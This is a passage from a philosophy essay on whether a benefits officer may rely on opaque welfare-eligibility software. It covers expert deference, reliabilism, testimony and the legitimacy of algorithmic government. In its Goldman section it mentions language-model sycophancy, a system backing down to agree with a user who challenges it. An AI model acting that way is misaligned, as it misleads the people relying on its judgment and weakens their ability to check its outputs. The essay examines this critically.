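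Raz also thinks that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it was based on. The authority has already taken those reasons into account, so someone who weighed them again alongside the directive would be counting them twice. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extends both ideas to belief. On her view, if someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief gives them a reason that replaces their own.

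Replacement might be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is right about 95% of files, that the officer alone would be right about 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 files, they will disagree on about 230, with the software right on 190 of those and the officer on 40. If she followed her own view whenever they disagreed, she would correct 40 mistakes and make 190 new ones. She improves on the software only if she can identify disagreements in which she is probably right, and feeling sure may be a poor way to identify them.

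The rival position is the total evidence view, which Bell (2026) extends from human experts to AI in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. On this view, the software's recommendation is one of the officer's reasons. It will usually outweigh the others because of the software's record, but it doesn't replace them. Jennifer Lackey has pressed the main objection to replacement, which is that a person who has set her own reasons aside has no basis for noticing when the authority says something outrageous.

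Defenders of replacement can partly answer this by pointing out that the software never had the brother's lease. The lease therefore isn't one of the reasons that the software's recommendation replaces, and the officer can act on it if she finds it. Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If exactly one number in a long column is a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anybody can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. He leaves open whether a clear mistake cancels an authority's directive.

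The two positions still differ when the officer has only a suspicion, based on the same records the software used. On Zagzebski's view, the suspicion should not affect what the officer believes, while on the total evidence view it carries a little weight, which may be enough to justify telephoning the landlord. The total evidence view seems better for an approver whose job is to catch errors, since a telephone call does much less harm than wrongly stopping a family's income.

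### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman thinks Hardwig makes a layperson's trust in experts sound blinder than it has to be. He describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree. Bell notes that people now face the same problem with AI systems. If the agency bought a second system, and it recommended that the family's payments continue, the officer would need a way to decide which of the two to believe.

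The officer could start with the arguments. Goldman thinks a novice who can't judge an expert's premises, as is often the case, can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other never has, the first probably knows more. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give those too. A language model can reply quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, so these signs are almost useless to the officer. She also can't conclude much if a system backs down when she challenges it, because language models tend to go along with the user, which is known as sycophancy. An argument is still useful if she can follow it well enough to check it herself, but then she is no longer deferring.

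Agreement among experts is the second kind of evidence. Suppose now that both systems recommend stopping the payments. Let H be the claim that the payments should stop, and let X and Y be the recommendations of the first and second systems. The officer should multiply her odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction measures how much she learns from the first system. The second measures how much more she learns when the second system agrees with the first. Goldman uses the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second fraction is 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing, even if the guru is very reliable. The same holds for a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, if he is as likely to agree when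 the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

Suppose that each system recommends a stop in 90% of cases where payments should stop and in 10% of cases where they shouldn't, and that the officer starts with even odds. After the first recommendation to stop, she should be 90% confident that stopping is right. If the systems make their mistakes independently, a second such recommendation should make her nearly 99% confident. If the second system always copies the first, she should stay at 90%. The second system might instead agree with 95% of the first one's correct stops and 60% of its mistaken ones, perhaps because both learned from the same payroll and address records. Its agreement should then raise her confidence only slightly, to about 93%.

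Goldman holds that a second source's agreement counts for more only if that source has some chance of noticing when the first is wrong. It could reach its view independently, for example by using tenancy records instead of postal addresses, or it could examine the first system's reasons critically. Coming from a different supplier does not guarantee that it does either.

The third kind of evidence is what other experts think of an expert, including formal credentials. An independent audit of an AI system should also count as some evidence. But credentials are informative about human experts partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones, and to keep them. Someone who has qualified as a doctor can usually also do many simpler things that the examiners never tested, and will still be able to do them next week. An AI system may pass a hard test and fail an easy one, and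 its supplier can change it overnight. Goldman reasonably infers that the students of a proven expert are probably competent themselves. The same inference from an old version of a system to its replacement is riskier, since an update may improve most results but make them worse for a few kinds of case.

Evidence about interests and biases applies quite well to an AI system too, although the interests belong to the people who make, sell and buy it. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An officer should give less weight to an accuracy figure from the supplier than to one from an auditor who gains nothing by it. She might also remember that the agency saves money whenever it stops a payment.

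Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. A novice seems to need expertise to know which of the expert's past answers were right, but Goldman replies that some questions become easy later. In 2000 an ordinary person could not work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair has worked.

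An AI system's track record is in one way easier to get than a person's, because the agency can test the system on a thousand old files in an afternoon. But if the system learned from those files, the test is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. If the system has since been updated, part of its record comes from a different system. Welfare decisions are also harder to check than eclipse predictions, because a family that has wrongly lost its income may not appeal, and the agency may then record the decision to stop payments as a success. To get a useful track record, the agency would need to investigate a random sample of files properly, including some where the software recommended no change.

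### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek combined several of these kinds of evidence in 2018 in a theory called computational reliabilism, which they first applied to computer simulations. It builds on reliabilism, Goldman's earlier account of justification, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm usually gives true outputs, even if nobody shows how it reached that particular one.

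People still need some way to tell which algorithms are reliable, and Durán describes three types of indicator:

- Technical performance. Developers have tested the outputs against real data, handled errors properly and used methods that have worked before. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- Scientific practice. The concepts and theories built into the algorithm are sound, and people who know the subject helped to build it. For the welfare software, this would include someone who knows what counts as living at an address.
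- Social assessment. Other people have debated the algorithm, tried it out and repeated its results, and could have rejected it.

Durán uses a notorious study to show that the first type isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people who weren't. Durán describes its score of 0.954 as about 95% accuracy, although strictly the score is the chance that the network ranks a random member of the first group above a random member of the second. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that someone was a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the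 network used nothing of what people know about these.

An algorithm may also be reliable in one place and not in another. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments successfully in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. (Local doctors can be wrong too, so this is only indirect evidence of error.)

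Durán admits that the theory does not say how to weight the indicators or what to do when they conflict. This is a serious gap for an agency that has good test results but an unhappy panel of caseworkers. The officer also cannot check most of the indicators herself, so she has to rely on whoever did.

### Rare errors and nobody to answer for them

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that reliabilism counts errors without considering how bad they are. If a face-recognition system with an excellent record places an innocent person at the scene of a crime, its error rate barely changes, but Humphreys thinks people should stop regarding it as reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such an error may be a random fault, in which case it is bad luck and the system can keep its reputation. If independent runs under similar conditions produce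 the same grave error, it is probably systematic, and one of the indicators was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Face recognition that developers had tested only on bare faces became less reliable when people wore masks. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, and nobody had checked whether it could distinguish them from her own.

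This is useful for finding out what went wrong, but less useful to an approver, because people realised they should have checked for pets' prescriptions only after the system had flagged a patient. The agency could likewise learn from the case of the officer's family that it should have checked for relatives who collect their post.

Nikolaj Pedersen raised another objection at the UC Irvine conference: a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. Image classifiers can go badly wrong after changes to a few pixels that no human would see, so Pedersen argues that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge. It is hard to say how far this applies outside image classification, but it distinguishes an output that is correct from one that would also have stayed correct after a small change in the data.

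Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, questions the comparison with Hardwig's physicists. The physicists can depend on one another because they are responsible agents, working in institutions that check their work and can hold them to account. Scientists also depend on instruments, but on the usual view this is acceptable only if someone trustworthy understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system gets its results. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of such reliance, not that it is always unjustified. Even if a good audit were enough for the officer to believe the output, there might still be nobody who could answer for it.

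### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London gives the best-known practical defence of relying on opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London thinks that medicine often has to rely on careful evidence that a treatment works, because its theories of why treatments work are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without being sure why it helps. They once gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives, until a trial found that more patients died with the drugs than without them. London argues that patients may suffer if people choose a less accurate system because they can explain it. He wants developers to test systems for a particular use and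 doctors to keep to that use.

The comparison with lithium is limited because a supplier can update software, whereas lithium does not change. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while a test on old files measures only whether the software's answers match the recorded ones. These differences are mainly reasons for better testing, which London would presumably welcome.

A more important difference is that a doctor who doesn't know how lithium works does know why she is prescribing it. The patient has bipolar disorder and lithium reduces relapses, and she can tell him so. London's examples are therefore good evidence that an approver doesn't need to know how a system reached its output. They are much weaker evidence that the officer doesn't need to know the reasons for stopping the payments, since the agency owes the family a decision under its income rules, and those rules are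 known, unlike the way lithium works.

### How a system that is right 95% of the time can mislead

Suppose the agency does test the software properly, on 1,000 files, and finds that it got 95% of them right. The test included 900 routine files and 100 that were unusual, for instance because relatives came and went or somebody's income varied from week to week.

| Kind of file | Files | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
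|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Unusual | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Unusual files make up a tenth of the total but account for 32 of the 50 mistakes, so the chance of a mistake in an unusual file is nearly one in three. An officer handling such a file who knows only the overall figure will think the chance is one in twenty.

The split also changes the result of Raz's test. If the officer would be right about 80% of either kind of file on her own, she does better overall by following the software on every file than by deciding alone. But she does better still by following it only on routine files, where it is right 98% of the time, and deciding the unusual ones herself, which would give her 962 correct files out of 1,000. So the software has authority over her for routine files but not for unusual ones, and its average accuracy doesn't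 show this difference.

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and the success rate differs between them. Stefan Buijsman argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that an AI system can be reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs, and that describing the process in more detail does not settle which range should count. A narrower class fits the family's case better but contains fewer test files, so the software's accuracy on it is less certain. The officer might want the software's accuracy on files in which a relative gets post at the family's address. If there were 12 of these in the test and the software was right about 5, its true accuracy on such files could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

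Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical methods can reduce the problem when a system makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for a single individual. The agency therefore has good reason to check the software's accuracy in many groups of families and to show officers the relevant figures. The officer would still not know the chance that this particular family is ineligible.

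The officer also has to recognise unusual files. The family's income-support file looks very routine, because nothing on her screen shows that the brother never lived there.

### What is left for the approver

If the officer has good evidence about the software and always follows its recommendation, the agency will make the same decisions it would have made without her. Her approval will still authorise those decisions, but it will not correct any of them. A manager, with an auditor's help, could judge once for the whole agency that the software should be followed.

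A defender of reliance could reply that the reviewer's job is to decide when to rely on the software. She would pass the routine files and stop at those where the software's record is poor or where she has information it lacks. That work would be worth paying for. But once she stops at a file, she can't use the software's good record on other files to decide this one, and she has to find out about the brother and the income rules for herself. It also remains unclear what her approval adds to the files she passes.

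## The view that a machine cannot vouch for what it says

The benefits officer could add her word to a file even if she passes it without checking. If she tells a family that their payments should stop, they can hold her responsible for that claim if it turns out to be false. Several philosophers think that people who give their word provide something that AI systems and even very accurate instruments can't.

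### What a speaker guarantees

In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) defends the assurance view of testimony. He argues that a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what gives the hearer a reason to believe it.

Moran thinks this reason is different in kind from ordinary evidence. Suppose the officer visits the flat across town and sees an envelope on the mat addressed to the mother's brother. This is some evidence that he lives there, but it is much weaker if she learns that the landlord put the envelope there for her to find. If the landlord instead tells her that the brother lives there, she knows from the start that he wants her to believe it. This doesn't spoil his statement, because he is offering his word, which she can accept or refuse. Philip Nickel adds that, on the assurance view, a hearer who believes a speaker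 doesn't weigh the statement as one more piece of evidence.

Telling someone something also changes who is at fault if it is false. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives Kant's example of a man who packs a suitcase to make an onlooker think he is leaving. He deceives the onlooker but doesn't invite them to believe anything. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that someone who only influences the evidence leaves the hearer responsible for the belief she forms. Someone who tells her something takes on part of that responsibility, and can be to blame if believing him gets her into trouble. A thermometer that reads 26°C in a cold room may also mislead her, but it isn't to blame in this sense.

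A speaker's guarantee isn't enough to make a belief reasonable, since people can vouch for things they know nothing about. Moran accepts that the guarantee gives a good reason to believe only if the speaker is also competent and trustworthy. So reliability still matters on the assurance view, but it doesn't fully explain why testimony gives us a reason to believe.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply a similar idea to AI. They start from the "responsibility gap", an older problem in the ethics of AI: machines can't be responsible for the harm they cause, and the people around them may have had too little control to deserve the blame. They argue that this also creates a gap in testimony:

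1. Asserting a claim is an act for which the speaker has to answer.
2. Only something that people can hold responsible for its acts can answer for them.
3. People can't hold machines responsible.
4. So machines can't assert claims, and their outputs aren't testimony.
5. So an output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it.

The idea that asserting is an act comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his account, people understand a claim only if they grasp what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who asserts that a wire is pure copper is committed to the claim that it conducts electricity, and can't consistently add that it is aluminium. If anyone challenges the assertion, the speaker is obliged to give reasons. The commitments also extend to action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no thought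 of grabbing a favourite toy and running, and so can't really mean the words.

Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation of why machines can't be responsible is more contentious. They think that holding someone responsible makes sense only if other people could tell, partly from his face, voice and body, whether he felt remorse. Nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. But readers who reject this explanation can keep the rest of the argument if they have another reason to think that machines can't be responsible, as most writers on the subject do.

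The last step seems too strong. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot isn't asserting anything, but Brandom agrees that a listener can infer that something red is there, as she could from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person can also watch a machine over time and form beliefs from its outputs. They would add that this person is responsible for those beliefs, and that when people seem to trust a machine directly, somebody has usually vouched for it already. This is a good point about who is responsible for a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is badly founded, so it does little to weaken the case for relying on a well-tested system.

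### What the approver takes on

If Sparrow and Flenady are right, the software can't vouch for its output, so the officer can't relay that output as testimony. She has to tell the family herself that they are ineligible. If the mother asks why and the officer replies that the system flagged them, she is giving an excuse, not a justification, a distinction Sparrow and Flenady take from the philosopher John McDowell. To justify the decision by pointing to the software, she would need reasons to think the software is right about files like this one.

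Having a person carry out an AI system's decision doesn't mean that anyone has answered for it if that person acts routinely. Sparrow and Flenady point out that soldiers routinely attacking targets listed by an AI system would be no better than an autonomous weapon doing the killing itself. Nobody would have properly answered for the claim that the people on the list were legitimate targets. An officer who approves every file unread does something similar, although the stakes are lower.

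It may still be unfair to make her answer for the claim. Sparrow and Flenady worry about people who never agreed to vouch for a machine or who couldn't have assessed its output. The officer did agree, in a sense, when she took the job, but the brother's lease was never on her screen. If she knew that the software infers where people live from their post, and she had time to telephone the landlord, it seems fair to blame her for not calling. If the agency gave her one minute per file and no telephone, most of the blame belongs to the managers who asked her to vouch for something she couldn't check.

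The officer can reduce the problem by being careful about what she asserts. She has no good basis for telling the mother "your brother lives with you", but she can vouch for "a payroll record lists your address as your brother's", and from that the mother also learns what to dispute. However, the agency can stop the payments only if the brother does live there, so the careful wording mainly helps the officer see what she still has to find out.

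### Neither colleague nor instrument

Koskinen's argument about science suggests that having a person approve a machine's output may not be enough, because there may be nobody behind the output to trust. The argument starts from what Koskinen calls the necessary trust view, which is widely accepted among philosophers who study scientific collaboration. On this view, scientists who depend on each other's work have to trust their colleagues to follow proper procedures, not to steal ideas, and to make acceptable choices about which risks of error to run. This trust is more than reliance because colleagues can betray it, for example by faking data, while a rope that breaks can only disappoint the climber who relied on it.

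People who rely on an ordinary instrument, such as a microscope, indirectly trust the makers who understand it. An opaque AI system differs from such an instrument because its computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow, including its developers. It also differs from a colleague because it can't take responsibility or betray anyone. Koskinen calls such systems quasi-agents because scientists depend on them in a way they used to depend only on people.

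Koskinen gives the example of a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that looks to people like a small psychedelic jumble of colours. When the patch is in view, image classifiers label the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else is there. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might well miss a less ridiculous mistake, and no one understands the whole system well enough to have warned her about it.

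One reply is that the scientist and the AI system could count as a single extended agent, with the human part answering for the whole, just as people answer for what they remember without knowing how memory works. Koskinen considers two versions of this reply. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the person to be able to respond if something goes wrong in the instrument, which the user of an opaque system often can't do. Andy Clark drops this requirement. Koskinen objects that scientists don't accept opaque thinking as a justification from people either. However a researcher arrived at a claim, she has to defend it with reasons that others can examine, and there may be no such reasons for the output of an opaque system.

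This also suggests when the problem goes away. Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless if AI systems only suggest hypotheses and scientists then justify them by other means. The agency could similarly use its software to choose which files to investigate, and stop payments only after a caseworker had established who lived at the address. The officer would then be relying on a colleague. (The agency would still have to answer for which families it chose to investigate.)

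Koskinen's standard may be too demanding where no independent justification is available. The makers of lithium tablets can answer for how well the tablets work, even though nobody is sure why they work. Value judgements hidden in a system that nobody fully understands are harder to answer for. For example, the agency can choose openly how many wrongful stops it will risk to prevent one overpayment, but the software may have learned to make other trade-offs that nobody chose.

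### Whether reliable words are enough

Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that a hearer's knowledge depends on the speaker's assurance. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she describes Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. Stella thinks evolutionary theory is false but considers it her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils seem to learn this from her, and Lackey concludes that what matters is whether the statement is reliable, not whether the speaker believes it. She also notes that an eavesdropper can learn as much from a conversation as a participant, although nobody has assured him of anything.

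These cases suggest that the officer could gain knowledge from the paragraph on her screen if such paragraphs are reliable. Lackey doesn't go this far, because she thinks only persons can give testimony. Her cases are less damaging to the assurance view as an account of who must answer for a claim. Stella's headteacher can discipline her if she teaches something false, and the eavesdropper has less right to complain than the person the speaker was addressing. The family needs the agency's belief to be well founded and needs somebody to answer for it.

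Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, agrees that AI systems lack intentions, can't be responsible and aren't proper objects of trust. Since people nevertheless learn things from them, Freiman proposes a separate category called AI-testimony, with three conditions:

- The output states something that could be true or false, or lets the recipient infer it.
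- An AI system generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, without direct human involvement.
- Receiving the output is similar, as an experience, to receiving testimony from a person.

A recorded announcement at a railway station doesn't qualify, because no AI system composed it. The officer's paragraph probably does, since it reads much like a note from a colleague. If she then writes to the family, a person is directly involved and the claim is hers. The intermediate category doesn't settle who is responsible for the original paragraph. Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system and leaves how to divide it among them for future work. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible*, argues that people can accept AI testimony without needing the intermediate category.

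*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) classifies beliefs by how the recipient takes the output. A recipient who takes it at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who infers something different from it regards the source as an instrument, even if the source is a person. For example, a researcher who knows that a man sees all colours reversed can learn that the sky is blue when he says it is yellow. A source used in this way must be stable but need not be accurate, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast.

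This would help the officer. At face value, her paragraph means that the family has a second earner. If she treats it as an instrument reading, it means only that a payroll record has listed their address since March, which is true even if the brother never lived there.

Iizuka also gives a simple model of someone who takes outputs at face value but ignores those that seem wrong. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the recipient judges it correctly, whether it is true or false. The probability that an output she accepts is true is

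$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If the system is right 60% of the time and she judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the outputs she accepts are true. But if she does no better than chance, *b* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *a*, the system's own accuracy. An officer in this position can still give a family her word, and they can still hold her to it, but her word gives them no additional reason to think that the claim is true.

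Bell doubts that new definitions help much with questions like these. Suppose a student generates several essays with language models, picks one and hands it in. Her professor might realize this and still learn something from the essay, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because a person selected it. Bell would rather treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, and see which conclusions about human testimony also apply to it. Adapting Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogies, he holds that a conclusion applies if the AI system shares the features that support it in the human case and no known difference undermines it.

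Bell notes, among other differences, that AI systems don't suffer the consequences of their mistakes, can't be sincere and aren't appropriate targets of resentment. He thinks these differences usually don't affect when people should defer, but they are very important on the assurance view. So by his own test, the comparison can help the officer decide what to believe, but it can't show that the software has vouched for anything.

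### Whether an institution can do the vouching

The officer may not have to vouch alone. Sparrow and Flenady accept that designers, manufacturers and regulators can vouch for a machine if they are suitably qualified and placed, and can usually tell whether it is working properly. These people don't always have to explain how the machine works, since it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found it reliable over time. Others can also stop accepting their word, much as later judges can overturn a precedent. So perhaps the supplier or the agency could vouch for the software, and the officer could rely on them as people crossing a bridge rely on its engineers.

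Whether this works depends on what the supplier guarantees. A supplier might honestly guarantee that no more than 5% of its software's recommendations to stop payments will be wrong. If the agency follows those recommendations and stops payments to 1,000 families, 50 of them wrongly, the supplier has kept its promise, but 50 families have lost money they were owed. The guarantee covers only the overall error rate, but the agency's letter to each family was about that household.

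The supplier has also given its guarantee to the agency and not to the families. On Hinchman's account, a speaker takes on responsibility towards a hearer by addressing her, and the supplier never addressed the mother. A satisfactory arrangement would therefore need at least three guarantees:

| Who gives it | To whom | What it covers | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Agency | Error rates for each kind of file, and notice of any change to the software | The supplier fixes the fault and pays for rechecking the affected files |
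| Agency | Officer | The accuracy of what it tells her about the software, and enough time and information for what she has to judge | The agency answers for errors she couldn't reasonably have found |
| Agency | Family | The claim that this household is ineligible, and the facts behind it | The agency restores the payments, repays what it withheld, covers losses such as late-rent charges and looks for other families affected by the same fault |

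These guarantees would partly solve the problem of unfair blame. Freiman cites Helen Nissenbaum's point that when many people contribute to a mistake, it may be hard to find anyone who meets the usual conditions for blame. But people can promise to put something right even if they aren't at fault, as a shop might replace a faulty kettle that it didn't make. If the agency promises to repay any family it wrongly cuts off, the mother doesn't have to prove which engineer or officer made the mistake. A supplier guarantees very little if it only warns users to check every output.

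Sparrow and Flenady's account of responsibility makes it hard to see how an institution could vouch for anything, because a company, like a machine, has no face that can show remorse. They could reply that an institution vouches only through people, in which case a named official should be ready to defend the decision. Or they could accept that a company is responsible because it can give reasons, pay compensation and change its conduct. That seems plausible, but it would mean that remorse isn't essential, and that a future AI system might also be responsible if it could do these things.

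Compensation also can't make an assertion honest. An agency might find it cheaper to repay the families who complain than to investigate before stopping their payments. It would then keep telling families they were ineligible without good reason to believe it. To vouch honestly for a decision to stop a household's payments, the agency needs adequate grounds for thinking that household is ineligible.

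## The view that legitimacy depends on public reasons and the power to contest

Suppose the agency does have adequate grounds. The brother really has moved in, the household is over the income limit, and a named official answers for the decision. But in its letter the agency tells the mother only that her payments have ended, and she has nobody to appeal to. The decision is correct, but she still seems to have a complaint. Her neighbours have one too, because nobody outside the agency can tell a correct decision from a careless or spiteful one. The complaint is about how the agency uses its power, so the benefits officer can't answer it just by understanding the case better.

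### Why being right is not enough

The political philosopher David Estlund argues against rule by experts, which he calls epistocracy. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the case for such rule, which Estlund rejects:

1. There are good and bad outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people ought to judge whether a way of making public decisions is legitimate.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes are good.
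3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if these people have sole or main authority.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

Estlund's objection applies even if experts know more. He holds that anyone who coerces people must be able to justify the procedure to them with reasons they can understand. Experts may be unable to do this, because they know more than they can put into words or because nobody else can follow their reasoning. Danaher adds that people may keep deferring to a group long after everyone has forgotten why it deserved deference.

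Danaher makes a parallel argument about "algocracy", his word for government organised around algorithms that collect and sort the information behind decisions. He says that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He compares this with Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is space. The workers know this saves room, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. Danaher thinks that when the state uses a system to coerce people, citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors it relies on, not just know its general purpose, though they don't need every technical detail.

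On this argument, requiring a human to approve the output doesn't solve the problem. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer can't either. If specialists can, the officer and any court that hears an appeal will have to take their word for it, which brings back rule by experts. Danaher also mentions chess teams that pair a person with a computer, where top players can be at a disadvantage because they are too inclined to second-guess the machine. A human reviewer might therefore get better results by deferring more, without understanding any more than before.

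Danaher thinks outcomes and procedures both matter to legitimacy, so he weighs the loss of comprehension against the benefits of algorithms. They may find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they might be less biased than officials. He therefore doesn't conclude that governments should give them up. *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a response to Danaher, also finds good reasons for governments to use algorithmic decision support.

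A decision can be transparent even when the computation behind it is opaque. Even if nobody can trace how the welfare software matched the family's records, the agency can still tell the mother which facts and rule it relied on, and she can dispute both. She would be much worse off if the software gave the family a fraud score of 94 and the agency stopped the payments because of that score.

### Lazar's argument from power

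Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, tries to show why people who use AI to make decisions about others owe explanations at all. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems give some people new power over others and intensify the power that some already have.
2. In general, such power is permissible only if those who hold it exercise it legitimately and with proper authority, as well as for good ends.
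3. Power meets these standards only if reasonably competent members of the political community can determine that it does.
4. They can determine this only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them.
5. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions and their tools.

Lazar uses "power" to mean one-way control, such as the agency's ability to change the family's prospects when the family can't do the same to the agency. AI can also concentrate power. If a company supplies the software that many courts use in bail decisions, its chief executive can affect all those courts by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

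The second premise separates how people use power from who uses it. Legitimacy requires limits on power, rules that people know in advance, similar treatment of similar cases, and ways to challenge decisions. Authority requires that the community has authorised the decision-maker, typically through a democratic process. Lazar thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, but he allows that high enough stakes can sometimes override both requirements.

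The third premise is the most contentious. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people it picks, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The stranger can't show that he is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has not given him any authority.

This is convincing about authority, but a badge would solve the constable's problem without explaining why he stopped one person and not another. Lazar needs further reasons for thinking that the powerful must explain how they decide. One is that nobody can enforce a rule against improper evidence without knowing what evidence an agency used. Another is that, in Lazar's view, a community is less self-governing if it can't know why its officials act as they do in its name. Similarly, someone who makes every decision by horoscope,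 and happens to do well, seems less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right.

### What the agency must explain, and to whom

For the welfare agency, Lazar's requirements would include being able to explain:

- which rule the software applies, and whether anybody altered the rule to make it easier to compute
- what data the software uses, and whether those data are proper evidence of where someone lives
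- whether it treats like families alike, which the agency could test by changing a feature that shouldn't matter, such as race, and seeing whether the recommendation changes
- whether a small change in the records would reverse the result
- who designed, bought and approved the system, and who gave each of them the authority to do so.

Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of demands for people to repay benefits, failed on the first point. It averaged people's income over time, so it could misjudge anyone whose earnings varied, and Lazar notes that the government had no right to apply such a rule. Having an officer check the arithmetic on every demand before approving it would not have helped, because the rule itself was wrong.

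Lazar thinks the powerful owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to if asked. Often they can explain the system as a whole, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. If publishing the details would help people cheat, they can explain the system to elected representatives instead. The mother still has a claim of her own, because Lazar's standards of legitimacy entitle anyone facing an adverse decision to see the evidence and reasons and to defend themselves.

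The officer herself has relatively little to do on this account. She must have the authority to decide, follow the published rule and leave a record of what she relied on. She doesn't need the abilities that Hills describes. Some critics object that human decision-makers rarely know their own real reasons, so it is unfair to demand explanations from machines. Lazar replies that an institution can state its procedures, its evidence and its official rationale without examining anyone's private motives. (Whether an explanation that the software generates gives its real grounds is a separate question.)

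He also responds to London's examples from medicine, arguing that patients can reasonably accept a treatment that works for unknown reasons because researchers can test it in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. Government decisions often lack these features. The family, for instance, can't assume that an agency that stands to save money shares their interests.

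### Whether opacity itself is the problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies the connection between opacity and legitimacy. Opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations that those in power owe the public. If the mother has a right to answer the evidence against her, the agency violates it by hiding that evidence, but it probably violates nobody's rights by using an inscrutable program to plan its cleaning rota.

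Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force than to human rulers. On this view, people who think rule by algorithm is illegitimate need a new explanation of why.

The first claim seems right, and Lazar could accept most of it, since his objection to opacity is that it stops people from holding the powerful to account. The second claim doesn't excuse the welfare agency. Its software may owe the family nothing, but the agency still owes them reasons and a hearing, and buying software doesn't remove these duties. Human approval therefore has a purpose even when the approver corrects no mistakes, because it keeps the decision with people who have duties to the family, though they still have to perform those duties.

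### Explanations that leave citizens dependent

Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, agrees that governments should explain their algorithms, but thinks two popular kinds of explanation can increase the power of the people who give them.

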